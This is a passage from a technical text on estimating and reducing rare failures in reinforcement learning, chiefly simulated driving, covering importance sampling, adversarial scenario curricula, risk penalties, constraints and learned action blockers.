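A filter discards uninformative steps but does not make hazards occur more often. In a simulator, the designers can create them. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road on every simulated trip of the running example, and the designers know that this happens on 1 real trip in 1,000. They multiply each trip's gradient contribution by 0.001 to correct for the higher frequency. An estimate accurate to 10% then takes about 1,460 episodes instead of 1.56 million. About 146 of them end in a crash, nearly as many as before, so the reduction comes almost entirely from not simulating uneventful trips. The event classifier indicates which situations to simulate.

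### Exact weights

*Importance sampling* draws episodes from a changed distribution $q$, called the *proposal*, and multiplies each episode's contribution by a weight:

$$\nabla p = \mathbb{E}_q[\,w(\tau)\,I(\tau)\,S(\tau)\,], \qquad w(\tau) = \frac{P_\theta(\tau)}{q(\tau)}.$$

Averaging over $q$ multiplies each term by $q(\tau)$, which cancels the denominator and leaves the original gradient. This works for any proposal that gives nonzero probability to every trajectory in which the event can occur. Computing the weight doesn't require the full probability of a trajectory, because factors that the proposal leaves unchanged cancel from the ratio. In the example, only the hazard rate changes, so the weight is 0.001/1.

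The classifier's predictions affect this formula only through $q$, and the weights correct for whatever $q$ the designers chose. A poor classifier therefore makes the estimate noisier but adds no bias, as the table illustrates.

| Share of simulated trips with a hazard | Episodes for 10% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.05% (half the natural rate) | 3.1 million |
| 0.1% (natural rate) | 1.56 million |
| 1% | 156,000 |
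| 50% | 3,000 |
| 100% | 1,460 |

This makes some classifiers useful as guides even if they are useless as replacements for the outcome. The classifier that predicted a risk of 0.10 for both braking and swerving gave a gradient of zero when its predictions replaced the outcome. When it is used as a guide, the simulator samples hazards more often without changing how often the agent brakes or swerves in them, so 1,460 episodes are enough. The classifier that predicted 0.11 for braking and 0.09 for swerving trained the agent to swerve when its predictions replaced the outcome. If the simulator instead uses it to make the agent brake in 55% of hazards rather than 50%, the estimate takes about 1,600 episodes and still has the correct average.

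Importance sampling reduces the number of episodes needed to encounter the rare event, but it doesn't make credit assignment easier. With 100 harmless choices in every episode, sampling only hazards still takes about 158,000 episodes. Filtering out the harmless choices brings this back to 1,460.

### The best proposal

Let $g(\tau) = I(\tau)S(\tau)$ be an episode's contribution to the gradient. The variance of the weighted estimate is $\sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)^2 g(\tau)^2/q(\tau)$ minus the squared gradient, and it is smallest when

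$$q^*(\tau) \propto P_\theta(\tau)\,|g(\tau)|.$$

With many parameters, replacing $|g|$ with the length of the gradient vector minimises the sum of the variances. In the single-choice example, this proposal simulates only crashes and needs about 56 episodes. Some noise remains because crashes after braking and crashes after swerving push the parameter in opposite directions.

The best proposal for estimating the crash probability $p$ is $P_\theta(\tau) I(\tau)/p$. Every episode simulated from it is a crash with weight exactly $p$, so one episode gives $p$ exactly. But building this proposal requires knowing $p$ and which episodes crash. The best proposal for estimating the gradient requires similar knowledge.

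A learned risk score can stand in for this missing knowledge. The right way to use it depends on how much of the episode the simulator controls. Corso and colleagues consider simulators that control every source of randomness. For a state $s$ and action $a$, their ideal proposal is

$$q^*(a \mid s) = \pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)},$$

where $Q$ is the risk after the action and $V$ is the average risk in the state. When the outcome remains random after the simulator has made its choice, the best proposal for measuring a failure rate is the original probability times the *square root* of the risk, as Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, show.

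In the running example, the simulator can choose the hazard and the action but not whether a crash follows. Sampling actions in proportion to risk makes the agent swerve in 90% of hazards. This still takes 1,460 episodes, no fewer than leaving the agent's choices alone, because each of the few crashes after braking now carries nine times the weight of a crash after swerving. The square-root rule makes the agent swerve in 75% of hazards and takes 1,150 episodes.

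### Measuring a failure rate

Most research on these methods evaluates a fixed policy. Frank and colleagues study the simplest form of control, in which the simulator has one adjustable setting for how often the event occurs. Their algorithm keeps separate running averages of how much the event and ordinary transitions contribute to a state's value. It then sets the simulated event rate to the event's share of the total, within limits that keep both kinds of transition possible.

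They tested it on a simulated telecommunications network linking ten cities, where each link failed about once every 1,460 days. The algorithm raised the failure rate to about once every 54 days. Its estimate of the policy's value settled quickly, while estimates from ordinary temporal difference learning were noisy and converged slowly. On smaller random problems with an event probability of 0.001, the ordinary method remained less accurate even with 2,300 times as many steps of data.

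Usually no single setting produces failures, so designers have to learn which conditions are dangerous. A well-trained agent may fail too rarely to provide examples. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained their failure predictor on weaker agents, which fail more often, and used it to choose the conditions for testing the stronger one. To estimate the failure rate within a factor of 3, their method needed 750 episodes on a driving task, compared with 11,000 for plain sampling, and 15,000 on a simulated humanoid, compared with 510,000.

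This approach relies on weak and strong agents failing in similar conditions. That holds in the running example, where pedestrians remain the main danger even after the agent has learned to brake 95% of the time. It would not hold for a failure that appears only late in training, such as braking so hard that the car behind hits the agent, because the weaker agents' data would contain no examples.

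*Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents accelerated policy evaluation, a method that changes the environment at every step instead of only at the start. It treats the surroundings as an adversary, making another car's action more likely in the simulation if that action raises the predicted probability of a crash. In a left-turn scenario with a true crash rate of 1.70 per million, the trained adversary caused a crash in 75% of episodes, and the crash-rate estimate settled within about 1,000 episodes.

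Xu and colleagues compare this with the 1.76 million episodes that plain sampling needs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. To estimate the crash rate to within 10%, plain sampling would need about 59 million episodes, but their own estimate was much less accurate than that. Over five runs, it was too high by 1.08 per million on average, with a standard deviation of 2.88 per million, which is larger than the true rate. The method found the right order of magnitude from very little data, but a single run is weak evidence of whether one policy is twice as safe as another.

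The method also loses some of the protection of exact weights, because its final estimate is the prediction of a learned model. It trains this model on weighted one-step targets, and any error in the model becomes an error in the reported crash rate. The proof of convergence covers only small problems in which the method stores a separate value for each state. A safer design would use the learned model to choose the episodes and then compute the estimate from the weighted outcomes.

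### A type of failure that the sampler misses

Suppose oncoming cars cross the centre line on 1 trip in 1,000, and one in ten of these trips ends in a crash whatever the agent does. These crashes double the crash probability in the running example to 0.0002. If the proposal simulates only pedestrians, the estimate converges to 0.0001, half the true rate. After 900 episodes, its measured standard error is 10%, and running more episodes shrinks that error without correcting the estimate. The sampled data don't reveal the problem, because every weight is 0.001 and no crash looks unusual.

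Giving the missing type a tiny probability removes the bias in theory but hardly helps in practice, because the estimate is correct only on average over many batches of trips and the designers will probably run only one. Suppose the simulator produces an oncoming car on 1 trip in 100,000, and each such trip has a weight of about 100. A batch of 1,000 trips then has a 99.9% chance of containing no crash with an oncoming car, which leaves the estimate at about half the true value. About one batch in 1,000 contains such a crash, which adds 0.1 to the estimate, 500 times the true crash probability.

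Xu and colleagues saw a similar problem with one of their comparison methods, a version of the *cross-entropy method*, which repeatedly shifts the proposal towards the failures it has already found. In the left-turn scenario, it produced more crashes than accelerated policy evaluation, yet estimated a crash rate near zero with almost no variation between runs. Xu and colleagues suspect that its proposal concentrated on only some of the ways to crash.

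Standard accuracy measures can give better scores to methods that fail in this way. Xu and colleagues report an error measure that combines bias and variation. The cross-entropy method scored 1.70 per million, better than the 3.07 for accelerated policy evaluation. Plain sampling, which hardly ever produced a crash, also scored 1.70. If an event is rare enough, a method that always estimates zero can score better than one whose estimates have the right order of magnitude.

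Corso and colleagues designed their algorithms partly to avoid missing failure types. The version that performed best works as follows:

1. Simulate a batch of episodes from the current proposals and compute each weight, using the average of the proposals' probabilities as the denominator.
2. Rank the episodes by a measure of how close they came to failure. If too few failed, temporarily count the highest-ranked share as failures.
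3. Assign each episode to the proposal most likely to have produced it.
4. Update each proposal to make the actions in its own failures more likely, with each failure counting in proportion to its weight.
5. Repeat until the simulation budget runs out, then estimate the failure rate from all the weighted episodes, using the true definition of failure.

They tested it on a controller that balances a pendulum against random pushes. The pendulum can fall to the left or the right, and with continuous pushes it fell in about 20 of every million episodes. Each method had 50,000 episodes per run, in which plain sampling would produce about one failure. With a single proposal, the estimate was 51% too low on average, because the proposal tended to find only one direction of fall. Its standard deviation across ten runs was 2% of the true rate, the smallest of any method they tested. With two proposals,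 each specialised in one direction, the estimate was 4% too low on average, with a standard deviation of 12%. The reference failure rate came from about 98 failures in 5 million plain episodes, so it is uncertain by about 10%, and the remaining bias could be zero.

Two proposals work well here because the designers know that there are two ways to fall. On a road, nobody knows in advance how many ways there are to fail. A standard precaution is to draw some "natural" episodes from the original distribution, which limits how large any weight can become. If a tenth of the episodes are natural, no weight exceeds 10. This limits the variance but does not make the missing failures much easier to find. In the example, a set of 100 natural trips would have only a 1% chance of including a centre-line crash. Corso and colleagues found that this precaution did not improve their results, probably in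 part because the natural episodes contained no failures.

They also tested a version that learns a risk critic and samples in proportion to its predictions. With two proposals and continuous pushes, its average absolute error was 30%, compared with 10% for the version above, so a learned risk score does not always guide sampling better than the failures found so far. They suggest that training from a shared store of old episodes led both proposals to try to cover both directions of fall, which made them harder to train.

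### Long episodes

When a proposal changes many decisions in an episode, the weight is a product with one factor for each changed decision. The average weight stays at 1, but its variance can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. If the factors are independent and each has a mean square of $1+c$, then after $T$ steps

$$\mathbb{E}_q[w^2] = (1+c)^T.$$

Even small changes to the agent's action probabilities, repeated over many choices, can greatly increase the number of episodes needed. Suppose the agent chooses between two equally good lanes with probability 0.5 each, and the proposal changes this to 0.6 and 0.4. The mean square of one factor is $0.25/0.6 + 0.25/0.4 \approx 1.042$. After 100 such choices, the mean square of the whole weight is about 59. If the proposal in the running example forces the hazard and also makes this unnecessary change, the number of episodes rises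 from 1,460 to about 93,000, even when a separate parameter governs the lane choices. After 1,000 choices, the mean square is about $5 \times 10^{17}$, and no realistic number of episodes would be enough.

Corso and colleagues used pendulum episodes of only 20 steps, so their results don't show whether the method works over hundreds of steps. Their initial experiments with actions that had many components failed, which they attribute to the difficulty of approximating complex distributions in many dimensions.

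One way to avoid a long product of likelihood ratios is to change fewer decisions. Uesato and colleagues change only the conditions of each test. A more flexible method uses a classifier to identify critical states and changes decisions only there. The simulator follows the original distribution in all other states, so their ratios are exactly 1. Dense learning uses this method in its safety tests.

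Methods based on temporal difference learning can correct each step separately, but they then rely on accurate learned predictions. For problems too large for a table of values, Frank and colleagues still needed a running product of weights, which they warn can cause high variance. They could drop the product when ordinary states and event states used separate features. Designers can cap the weights, but this makes the estimated failure rate too low. The cap removes the most weight from failures to which the proposal gave low probability, which are already the ones sampling is most likely to miss.

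### Training the policy

A proposal that is good for measuring a failure rate can be inefficient for training. Suppose rocks fall onto the road on 1 trip in 1,000 and cause a crash half the time, whatever the agent does. If the simulator chooses hazards by the square-root rule, about 69% of its trips contain falling rocks and 31% contain pedestrians. This mix helps measure the total crash rate, but the agent can learn nothing from the trips with rocks.

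Ciosek and Whiteson (2017), in *OFFER*, instead choose the proposal to reduce the variance of the policy gradient. Their method assumes a simulator with adjustable conditions, such as the wind in a helicopter simulation, and trains the policy and the proposal together:

1. Run an episode with the current policy, in conditions drawn from the current proposal.
2. Divide the real probability of those conditions by their probability under the proposal to get the weight.
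3. Multiply the ordinary policy gradient by the weight and update the policy. Each parameter has its own step size, because parameters that matter only in rare conditions may have much larger gradients.
4. Change the proposal's parameters $\psi$ to reduce the variance of the weighted gradient, then start again.

For step 4, let $g$ be the episode's unweighted policy gradient. The derivative of the total variance is

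$$-\mathbb{E}_q\big[\,w^2\,\|g\|^2\,\nabla_\psi \log q_\psi\,\big],$$

so each update makes conditions more likely if they produced a large weighted gradient. The method needs neither a classifier nor a definition of the rare event.

Ciosek and Whiteson tested the method on a modified version of mountain car, a task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. In 1% of episodes, the landscape shifted and all penalties were 1,000 times larger. The learned proposal distribution produced these rare episodes about 80% of the time when the agent could tell the two kinds apart, and about 90% when it could not. Both rates are plausible, since the rare episodes would account for about 91% of the expected total penalty if the two kinds were otherwise similar.

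Averaged over 48 runs, the method greatly outperformed an ordinary policy gradient, whose overall performance barely improved. The ordinary method did learn, but mostly about the common episodes, which hardly affected the total penalty. In a robot-arm task where a wall was occasionally close, only the new method learned to avoid the wall.

They prove that the policy converges to a local optimum for any proposal that gives every outcome some probability, so a poor proposal slows training but does not change the policy it reaches. The proof assumes that the policy starts close enough to the optimum and that the gradient estimates have bounded moments, which very large weights can violate. An event with a probability of 1% is common enough to turn up by chance when sampling from the proposal, but if the event occurred once in a million episodes, step 4 would have almost nothing to learn from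 until the first occurrence. A classifier trained on near misses or on weaker agents could provide a better starting proposal.

In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022) use a cross-entropy sampler to train policies for a different objective, the average return in the worst few per cent of episodes. Ordinary training for this objective discards all other episodes. Their sampler shifts the environment's conditions towards those that led to poor returns, and importance weights correct for the shift. They found that an agent that learns only from its worst episodes can overlook successful strategies, so training begins with all episodes and gradually narrows to the worst ones. The method produced more risk-averse policies in maze navigation, driving and resource allocation.

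### A curriculum without weights

Driving researchers often use predicted risk to choose training scenarios without correcting for that choice. For example, the recent preprint *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) presents AlignADV, a method that trains a driving policy on a mixture of recorded traffic and generated scenarios in which another vehicle behaves dangerously. A predictor estimates the probability $\hat p$ that the current policy will complete each scenario, and AlignADV selects training scenarios in proportion to $1-\hat p$. The predictor's inputs include the policy's actions in 149 standard situations, so its predictions can change as the policy learns, without every scenario being simulated again.

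Mei and colleagues also adjust the scenario generator so that a crash is nearly always avoidable, which addresses the problem of the falling rocks. They test each generated scenario with a rule-based expert driver that knows the other vehicles' future movements, then train the generator to produce more scenarios that the expert can survive. This raised the share of solvable scenarios from 96.05% to 99.87%.

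The table shows crash rates on 98 test scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, with the standard deviation across training runs.

| Training scenarios | Normal traffic | Adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.65% ± 2.70% | 40.31% ± 1.49% |
| With standard generated scenarios | 15.95% ± 1.30% | 35.77% ± 1.95% |
| With solvable generated scenarios | 14.79% ± 2.57% | 33.27% ± 1.34% |
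| Solvable scenarios, selected by predicted failure | 11.80% ± 1.78% | 31.37% ± 3.51% |

The last two rows isolate the effect of the predictor. In normal traffic, it lowered the crash rate by about three percentage points, or roughly three scenarios out of 98. In adversarial traffic, the improvement of 1.9 points was smaller than the variation between training runs. With the predictor, the policy also got below a 16% crash rate in normal traffic sooner, after about 564,000 steps instead of 693,000. All these crash rates are far too high to show how the method would perform on rare failures.

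Mei and colleagues do not reweight the selected scenarios. Their stated objective is the average return over the curriculum's distribution, and the algorithm passes each selected episode to an ordinary reinforcement learning update. This changes what the policy learns to optimise. Suppose a lower speed halves the crash risk at a hazard from 0.10 to 0.05 but reduces reward by 1 unit on every trip, and a crash reduces reward by 1,000 units. On real roads, where one trip in 1,000 contains a hazard, the lower speed prevents an expected loss of $0.001 \times 0.05 \times 1{,}000 = 0.05$ units per trip, which is less than the 1 unit lost to the delay. If every training trip contains a hazard, it prevents an expected loss of 50 units per trip, and the agent learns to drive slowly everywhere.

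Designers who want that extra caution could request it explicitly by raising the crash penalty. In a curriculum, the amount of caution depends on the predictor and changes as the policy improves. A scenario that the predictor wrongly rates as solved also gets little training, and no weight makes up for this. The extra caution would be smaller for a policy that can recognise each situation and respond to it separately, because more practice in one situation would not have to change its behaviour in another. In the tests by Mei and colleagues, selecting scenarios by predicted failure slightly increased the share of the route that the policy completed in normal traffic, from 77.84% to 79.30%, with no obvious sign of excessive caution.

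Correcting for the selection of recorded scenarios would be easy, because the probability of selecting each one is already known. Correcting for the generated scenarios is harder, because the numerator of the weight is a scenario's natural probability, which requires an estimate of how often real drivers behave that way.

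## Penalties, constraints and blocked actions

Designers can also use predicted risk to change the agent's objective or to override its actions. These methods are meant to change the best policy, which importance weights leave unchanged, so errors in the classifier can cause errors in the agent's final behaviour.

Suppose the reward in the running example ignores crashes, and braking earns 120 units less than swerving because of the delay. Without a safety signal, the agent learns to swerve at every hazard, and its crash probability is 0.00018.

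### Three rules for the same hazard

A *penalty* multiplies the predicted risk of each action by a fixed price $\lambda$ and subtracts it from the reward:

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,\hat Q(s,a).$$

If the penalty applies once, at the hazard, and the predictions are exact, braking reduces the expected penalty by $0.16\lambda$, so the agent brakes if $\lambda$ is above 750.

A *constraint* sets a limit $d$ on the event probability $p$ and maximises the total reward $R$ within it:

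$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad p \le d.$$

Algorithms usually turn the limit back into a price, called a Lagrange multiplier, and adjust it during training:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat p - d)\big),$$

where $\hat p$ is the estimated event probability and $\eta$ a step size. The price rises while the policy is too dangerous and falls while it is safer than required. With $d = 0.00005$, the best policy brakes in 81% of hazards and swerves in the rest. It uses the whole risk allowance because every additional swerve earns reward.

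*Blocking* removes every action whose predicted risk is above a threshold $\varepsilon$:

$$\bar\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\mathbb{1}[\hat Q(s,a) \le \varepsilon]\;\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{b} \mathbb{1}[\hat Q(s,b) \le \varepsilon]\;\pi(b \mid s)}.$$

Here $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and the denominator rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, braking is the only action left at the hazard. The table shows how each rule responds when braking loses more reward.

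| Rule | Braking costs 120 units | Braking costs 240 units |
|---|---|---|
| No safety signal | Never brakes; crash probability 0.00018 | Never brakes; 0.00018 |
| Penalty, $\lambda = 1{,}000$ | Always brakes; 0.00002 | Never brakes; 0.00018 |
| Constraint, $d = 0.00005$ | Brakes in 81% of hazards; 0.00005 | Brakes in 81% of hazards; 0.00005 |
| Blocking above 0.05 | Always brakes; 0.00002 | Always brakes; 0.00002 |

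A large enough reward can outweigh a fixed penalty. Under the constraint, the multiplier rises from 750 to 1,500 to compensate. Blocking actions does not depend on reward, but it misses small risks that recur on every trip, such as driving fast. A filter that keeps only hazard steps misses them too.

The constraint is hard to enforce when the event is rare. When the crash probability is at the limit of 0.00005, a batch of 1,000 episodes contains no crash about 95% of the time, so the multiplier usually falls slightly. After a batch with one crash, it rises by 19 times as much. Using the classifier's average prediction for $\hat p$ gives a smoother signal, but the limit then applies to the predicted probability. If the classifier predicts half the true value for both risks, 0.01 and 0.09, the agent can meet the limit by braking in only half the hazards. Its true crash probability is then 0.0001,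 twice the limit.

### A penalty at every step

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, trained a "fear model" to predict whether a state would lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps, the fear radius. They added it to a DQN, an agent that learns the value of each action and usually picks the best. At every step, the method subtracts the fear model's output $F$ from the target for the value estimate:

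$$y_t = r_t + \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a') - \lambda F(s_{t+1}).$$

Here $Q$ is expected future reward, not risk. Lipton and colleagues trained $F$ on equal numbers of danger and safe states and did not correct for the imbalance in the real data, so $F$'s scores overstate the probability of a catastrophe.

In one toy task, a player earns more reward higher up a hill but dies if it steps over the edge. With a radius of 5 steps and $\lambda = 40$, every agent with the fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. The ordinary DQN kept dying periodically because it forgot past catastrophes once they became rare. In a pole-balancing task, some agents with a short radius failed repeatedly because their fear models reacted only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. Lipton and colleagues therefore widened the radius to 20.

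Lipton and colleagues also tested three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. The penalty raised the score in all three, but in Seaquest the agent died about as often as the ordinary DQN. They suggest that the agent may have found a strategy in which extra points made up for the deaths, as in the penalty row of the table above.

They prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a share $\epsilon$ of its time in danger states, the penalty lowers average reward per step by at most $\lambda\epsilon$. With $\lambda = 40$ and $\epsilon = 1\%$, the loss could be up to 0.4, a large part of the possible reward. The theorem does not limit the number of catastrophes.

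A per-step penalty also counts the same danger repeatedly. If the predictions are exact, the average predicted risk stays constant until the outcome is known, so the expected total penalty is $\lambda$ times the risk times the number of steps the danger lasts. If a crash comes 20 steps after the decision, braking becomes worthwhile at $\lambda = 37.5$ instead of 750. Halving the time step doubles the total penalty, although the danger is the same.

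Adding up a risk penalty over every step can reverse the agent's choice. Suppose braking leaves the car near the pedestrian for 20 steps at a risk of 0.02, while swerving takes 2 steps at a risk of 0.18. The expected penalties are $0.40\lambda$ for braking and $0.36\lambda$ for swerving, so the agent learns to swerve, although swerving is nine times as dangerous.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

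Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add a training signal without changing which policy is best. Their method, *potential-based shaping*, assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and rewards the change in potential:

$$r'_t = r_t + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

Over an episode, the discounted changes in potential cancel, except for the terms from the first and last states. If the potential is zero at the end of every episode, the changes add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state, so no action can affect it.

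The designers can set $\Phi(s) = -\lambda \hat V(s)$, where $\hat V(s)$ is the predicted risk in state $s$. Suppose, for simplicity, that $\gamma = 1$ and the predicted risk at the hazard is 0.10. Swerving raises the risk to 0.18, which subtracts $0.08\lambda$ from the reward, but resetting the potential to zero at the end of the episode adds $0.18\lambda$. Braking lowers the risk to 0.02, which adds $0.08\lambda$, and the reset adds another $0.02\lambda$. Both actions therefore receive a total shaping reward of $0.10\lambda$.

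Shaping therefore cannot make an agent avoid crashes unless the original reward penalises them. It only makes part of that signal arrive earlier. However, if a classifier wrongly rates braking as more dangerous than swerving, shaping based on it can slow learning but cannot change the best policy, whereas a plain penalty based on it would favour swerving.

The benefit of this shaping depends on the algorithm. If a policy gradient sums all later rewards without discounting, the shaping adds $\lambda \hat V(s_t)$ to the return after each step. This is equivalent to using the predicted risk as a baseline, which reduced the number of episodes needed in the single-choice example by only a tenth. Algorithms that learn from one-step predictions can gain more, because they no longer have to carry the crash signal back through every step.

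### Blocking with a learned classifier

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network classifier, called the Blocker, to take over from a human overseer. For about four and a half hours, a person watched an agent learn an Atari game, replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one and penalized the agent for trying it. The Blocker learned to imitate those decisions, then supervised the rest of the training.

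The catastrophes were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders, and deaths in Road Runner fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

A comparison agent received penalties for the same actions but was free to take them. It caused far fewer catastrophes than the agent without oversight, but its catastrophe rate did not appear to be heading to zero in any of the games. In Pong, the penalty was larger than any score the agent could gain, so the incentive to avoid catastrophes was strong enough. Saunders and colleagues attribute the remaining catastrophes there to forgetting.

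The experiments in "Trial without Error" used only catastrophes that the agent could avoid at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong is harder to prevent, because the decisive mistake often comes hundreds of frames earlier. A Blocker would need a much better model of the game to catch such mistakes.

Human labelling also becomes expensive when dangerous actions are rare. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time as

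$$\text{time per label} \times \text{observations per catastrophe} \times \text{catastrophes needed}.$$

For Pong, collecting 120 examples of catastrophes took about 4.4 hours (0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per catastrophe × 120 catastrophes). Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, only about 1 observation in 100,000 was catastrophic, and collecting the same number of examples would have taken 110 days. In the running example, with 1,000 steps per episode, an agent that brakes half the time swerves at a hazard in 1 of 2 million steps. A person would need to watch continuously for about six years to see 120 such swerves.

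*Learning to be Safe* reduces this problem by training the risk critic on an easier task, where failures are acceptable, and then using it to block actions on a harder one. It also adds a multiplier term to the policy's objective so that the policy learns to propose allowed actions. On the easier task, the method samples actions just below the risk threshold, where the critic most needs data.

In one simulated task, the agent has to reach a goal beyond two lava pits. It went around both pits with a threshold of 0.05 and between them with a threshold of 0.2. It fell into the lava in only 1% of episodes while training on the new task. A four-legged robot learning to run faster fell about 5% of the time, roughly a third as often as without the critic. When a robot hand had to rotate a cube, the agent trained with this method dropped it least often, but the unconstrained agent performed the task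 better.

The paper's safety guarantee relies on strong assumptions. The critic must be exact, its training data must cover the states and actions of the new task, and every safe state must have an action that can lead to another safe state. Any step that can lead directly to failure must also do so with a probability above the threshold. This last condition excludes many rare failures, such as a crash that directly follows an action 2% of the time when the threshold is 0.05.

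*Recovery RL* hands control to a second policy when the proposed action is too risky:

$$a_t = \begin{cases} a_t^{\text{task}} & \text{if } \hat Q(s_t,a_t^{\text{task}}) \le \varepsilon \\ a_t^{\text{recovery}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The task policy learns only to earn reward, while the recovery policy learns only to reduce predicted risk. After an override, the training data match the outcome to the action the task policy proposed, so that the task policy learns what follows from its own proposals.

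However, this can leave the task policy dependent on the override. In the running example, proposing to brake and proposing to swerve both result in braking, so they earn the same reward and training doesn't favor either. If the classifier later misses a hazard, the agent may swerve. The penalty that Saunders and colleagues applied to blocked proposals would make proposing to swerve earn less than proposing to brake.

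*Recovery RL* reports that its trade-off between task successes and violations was 2 to 20 times better than the next best method's in six simulated tasks, and 3 times better on a physical robot. This measure combines successes and violations, so it does not show how much the violation rate fell.

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* deliberately overestimates risk to allow for errors in the critic, but this also blocks more safe actions. The paper analyses the trade-off between safety and policy improvement and proves that convergence is eventually no slower than in standard reinforcement learning.

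### Most alarms are false

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when danger is rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 states is dangerous, and the classifier flags 99% of dangerous states and 1% of safe ones. By Bayes' rule,

$$\Pr(\text{danger} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.99 \times 0.001}{0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 0.09.$$

If 1,000 of a million states are dangerous and the classifier flags 990 of them along with 9,990 safe states, only about 9% of its alarms are correct. In the running example, with 20 dangerous steps in 1 of 1,000 trips, only 1 in 50,000 steps is dangerous. About 0.2% of the same classifier's alarms would then be correct, and it would raise about ten false alarms per trip.

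Whether a high rate of false alarms matters depends on what the agent loses at each alarm. In the earlier case, 1 in 1,000 states is dangerous. If the agent brakes at every alarm instead of swerving, and loses one second each time, then over a million states it loses 10,980 seconds and avoids about 158 crashes, since each correct alarm lowers the crash risk by 0.16. Losing 69 seconds per crash avoided is clearly worthwhile, even though 91% of the alarms are false.

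Lowering the alarm threshold can still be right when most of the additional alarms are false. Suppose a lower threshold catches 99.9% of dangerous states but flags 5% of safe ones. Per million states, it adds 9 correct alarms and 39,960 false ones. Avoiding each additional crash adds about 7.7 hours of delay. Most people would accept that delay if the crash could kill a pedestrian.

Lowering the alarm threshold can make the agent less safe if false alarms are themselves dangerous. Suppose unnecessary braking causes a rear-end collision one time in 10,000. At the original threshold, false alarms cause about one collision and correct alarms prevent 158 crashes. The additional alarms at the lower threshold cause about four more collisions and prevent only 1.4 more crashes.

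False alarms also interfere with training by blocking actions the agent needs to learn. As a practical compromise, Saunders and colleagues describe starting with a very low threshold and raising it until the agent can learn the task. But this sets the threshold by task performance, without directly checking how many dangerous actions get through.

Penalties and constraints can avoid part of this problem because they don't require a yes/no alarm. If the designers apply the full penalty at every alarm, about ten elevenths of the total penalty comes from safe states. If they instead multiply the penalty by the calibrated probability, each alarm reduces the agent's reward by only 9% of the full penalty. Blocking can't be scaled this way because an action is either available or not.

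### Recent systems

Systems from 2025 and 2026 often combine these rules. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, use one fear signal both to constrain the policy and to decide when an expert takes over. A group of models predicts the next state and the probability $\hat c$ of a safety violation. Fear is a weighted average of that probability and the models' uncertainty $\hat\sigma$:

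$$F_t = \beta\,\hat c_t + (1-\beta)\,\hat\sigma_t.$$

Training limits the average fear by adjusting a multiplier. An expert, either a person or another policy, takes over when fear exceeds a threshold. That threshold falls when the models have recently predicted the next state badly, so takeovers are more likely in unfamiliar situations. The agent then imitates the expert's actions, giving more weight to those its critic rates as better than its own.

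The table shows collision rates on 100 test scenarios based on recorded Waymo driving, averaged over five training runs. In the adversarial versions, other vehicles behave more dangerously. SAC is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and FNI-RL is an earlier method with a fear signal.

| Method | Normal traffic | Adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 21.2% | 43.8% |
| FNI-RL | 12.4% | 29.0% |
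| Hu and colleagues | 8.8% | 13.2% |

SAC had no expert to learn from, so comparing it with the new method does not isolate the effect of the fear signal. Tests on a small ground robot give a fairer comparison because they included HG-DAgger, which also learns from expert interventions. The robot reached its goal in all 80 trials with the new method and in 70 with HG-DAgger. However, a method with a true failure rate of nearly 4% could still complete 80 trials without a failure.

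Limiting the average fear signal does not limit crashes to a known rate, because fear combines the predicted risk of a violation with the models' uncertainty. With equal weights, a confident prediction of an 18% violation risk gives a fear of 0.09, while a safe state with an uncertainty of 0.4 gives 0.20. The uncertainty term can also stay low when the models are individually confident but disagree, because it averages the spread that each model predicts. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that fear may be miscalibrated when sensors fail or situations are highly unusual, and they do not present the method as a guarantee of safety.

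*UniIntervene++* (2026) trains an intervention agent alongside the main policy. This agent decides when to take over, what to do and when to return control, with a human available as a backstop. In most of the earlier human-in-the-loop systems it reviews, the operator was responsible for monitoring, timing and correction. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) continues the work on fear as an internal reward signal and draws on research into memory and biological fear.

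Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, examine an unwanted effect of constraints. A joint chance constraint requires the whole trajectory to stay safe with at least a given probability $\alpha$:

$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr(\text{every state is safe}) \ge \alpha.$$

If a failed run adds little to the total being minimized, the best policy may be to fail some of the time. Schmid and colleagues simulated a robot that had to reach a target with as little movement as possible, with $\alpha = 0.6$. The standard policy sometimes stayed near the start, because a failed run used almost no energy. When it did head for the target, it took a long, cautious route.

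The revised objective prevents failed runs from lowering the average cost. It also excludes some very high-cost safe runs, because the policy could otherwise reduce its cost by turning them into failures. The table shows the average movement cost in two of the four test environments.

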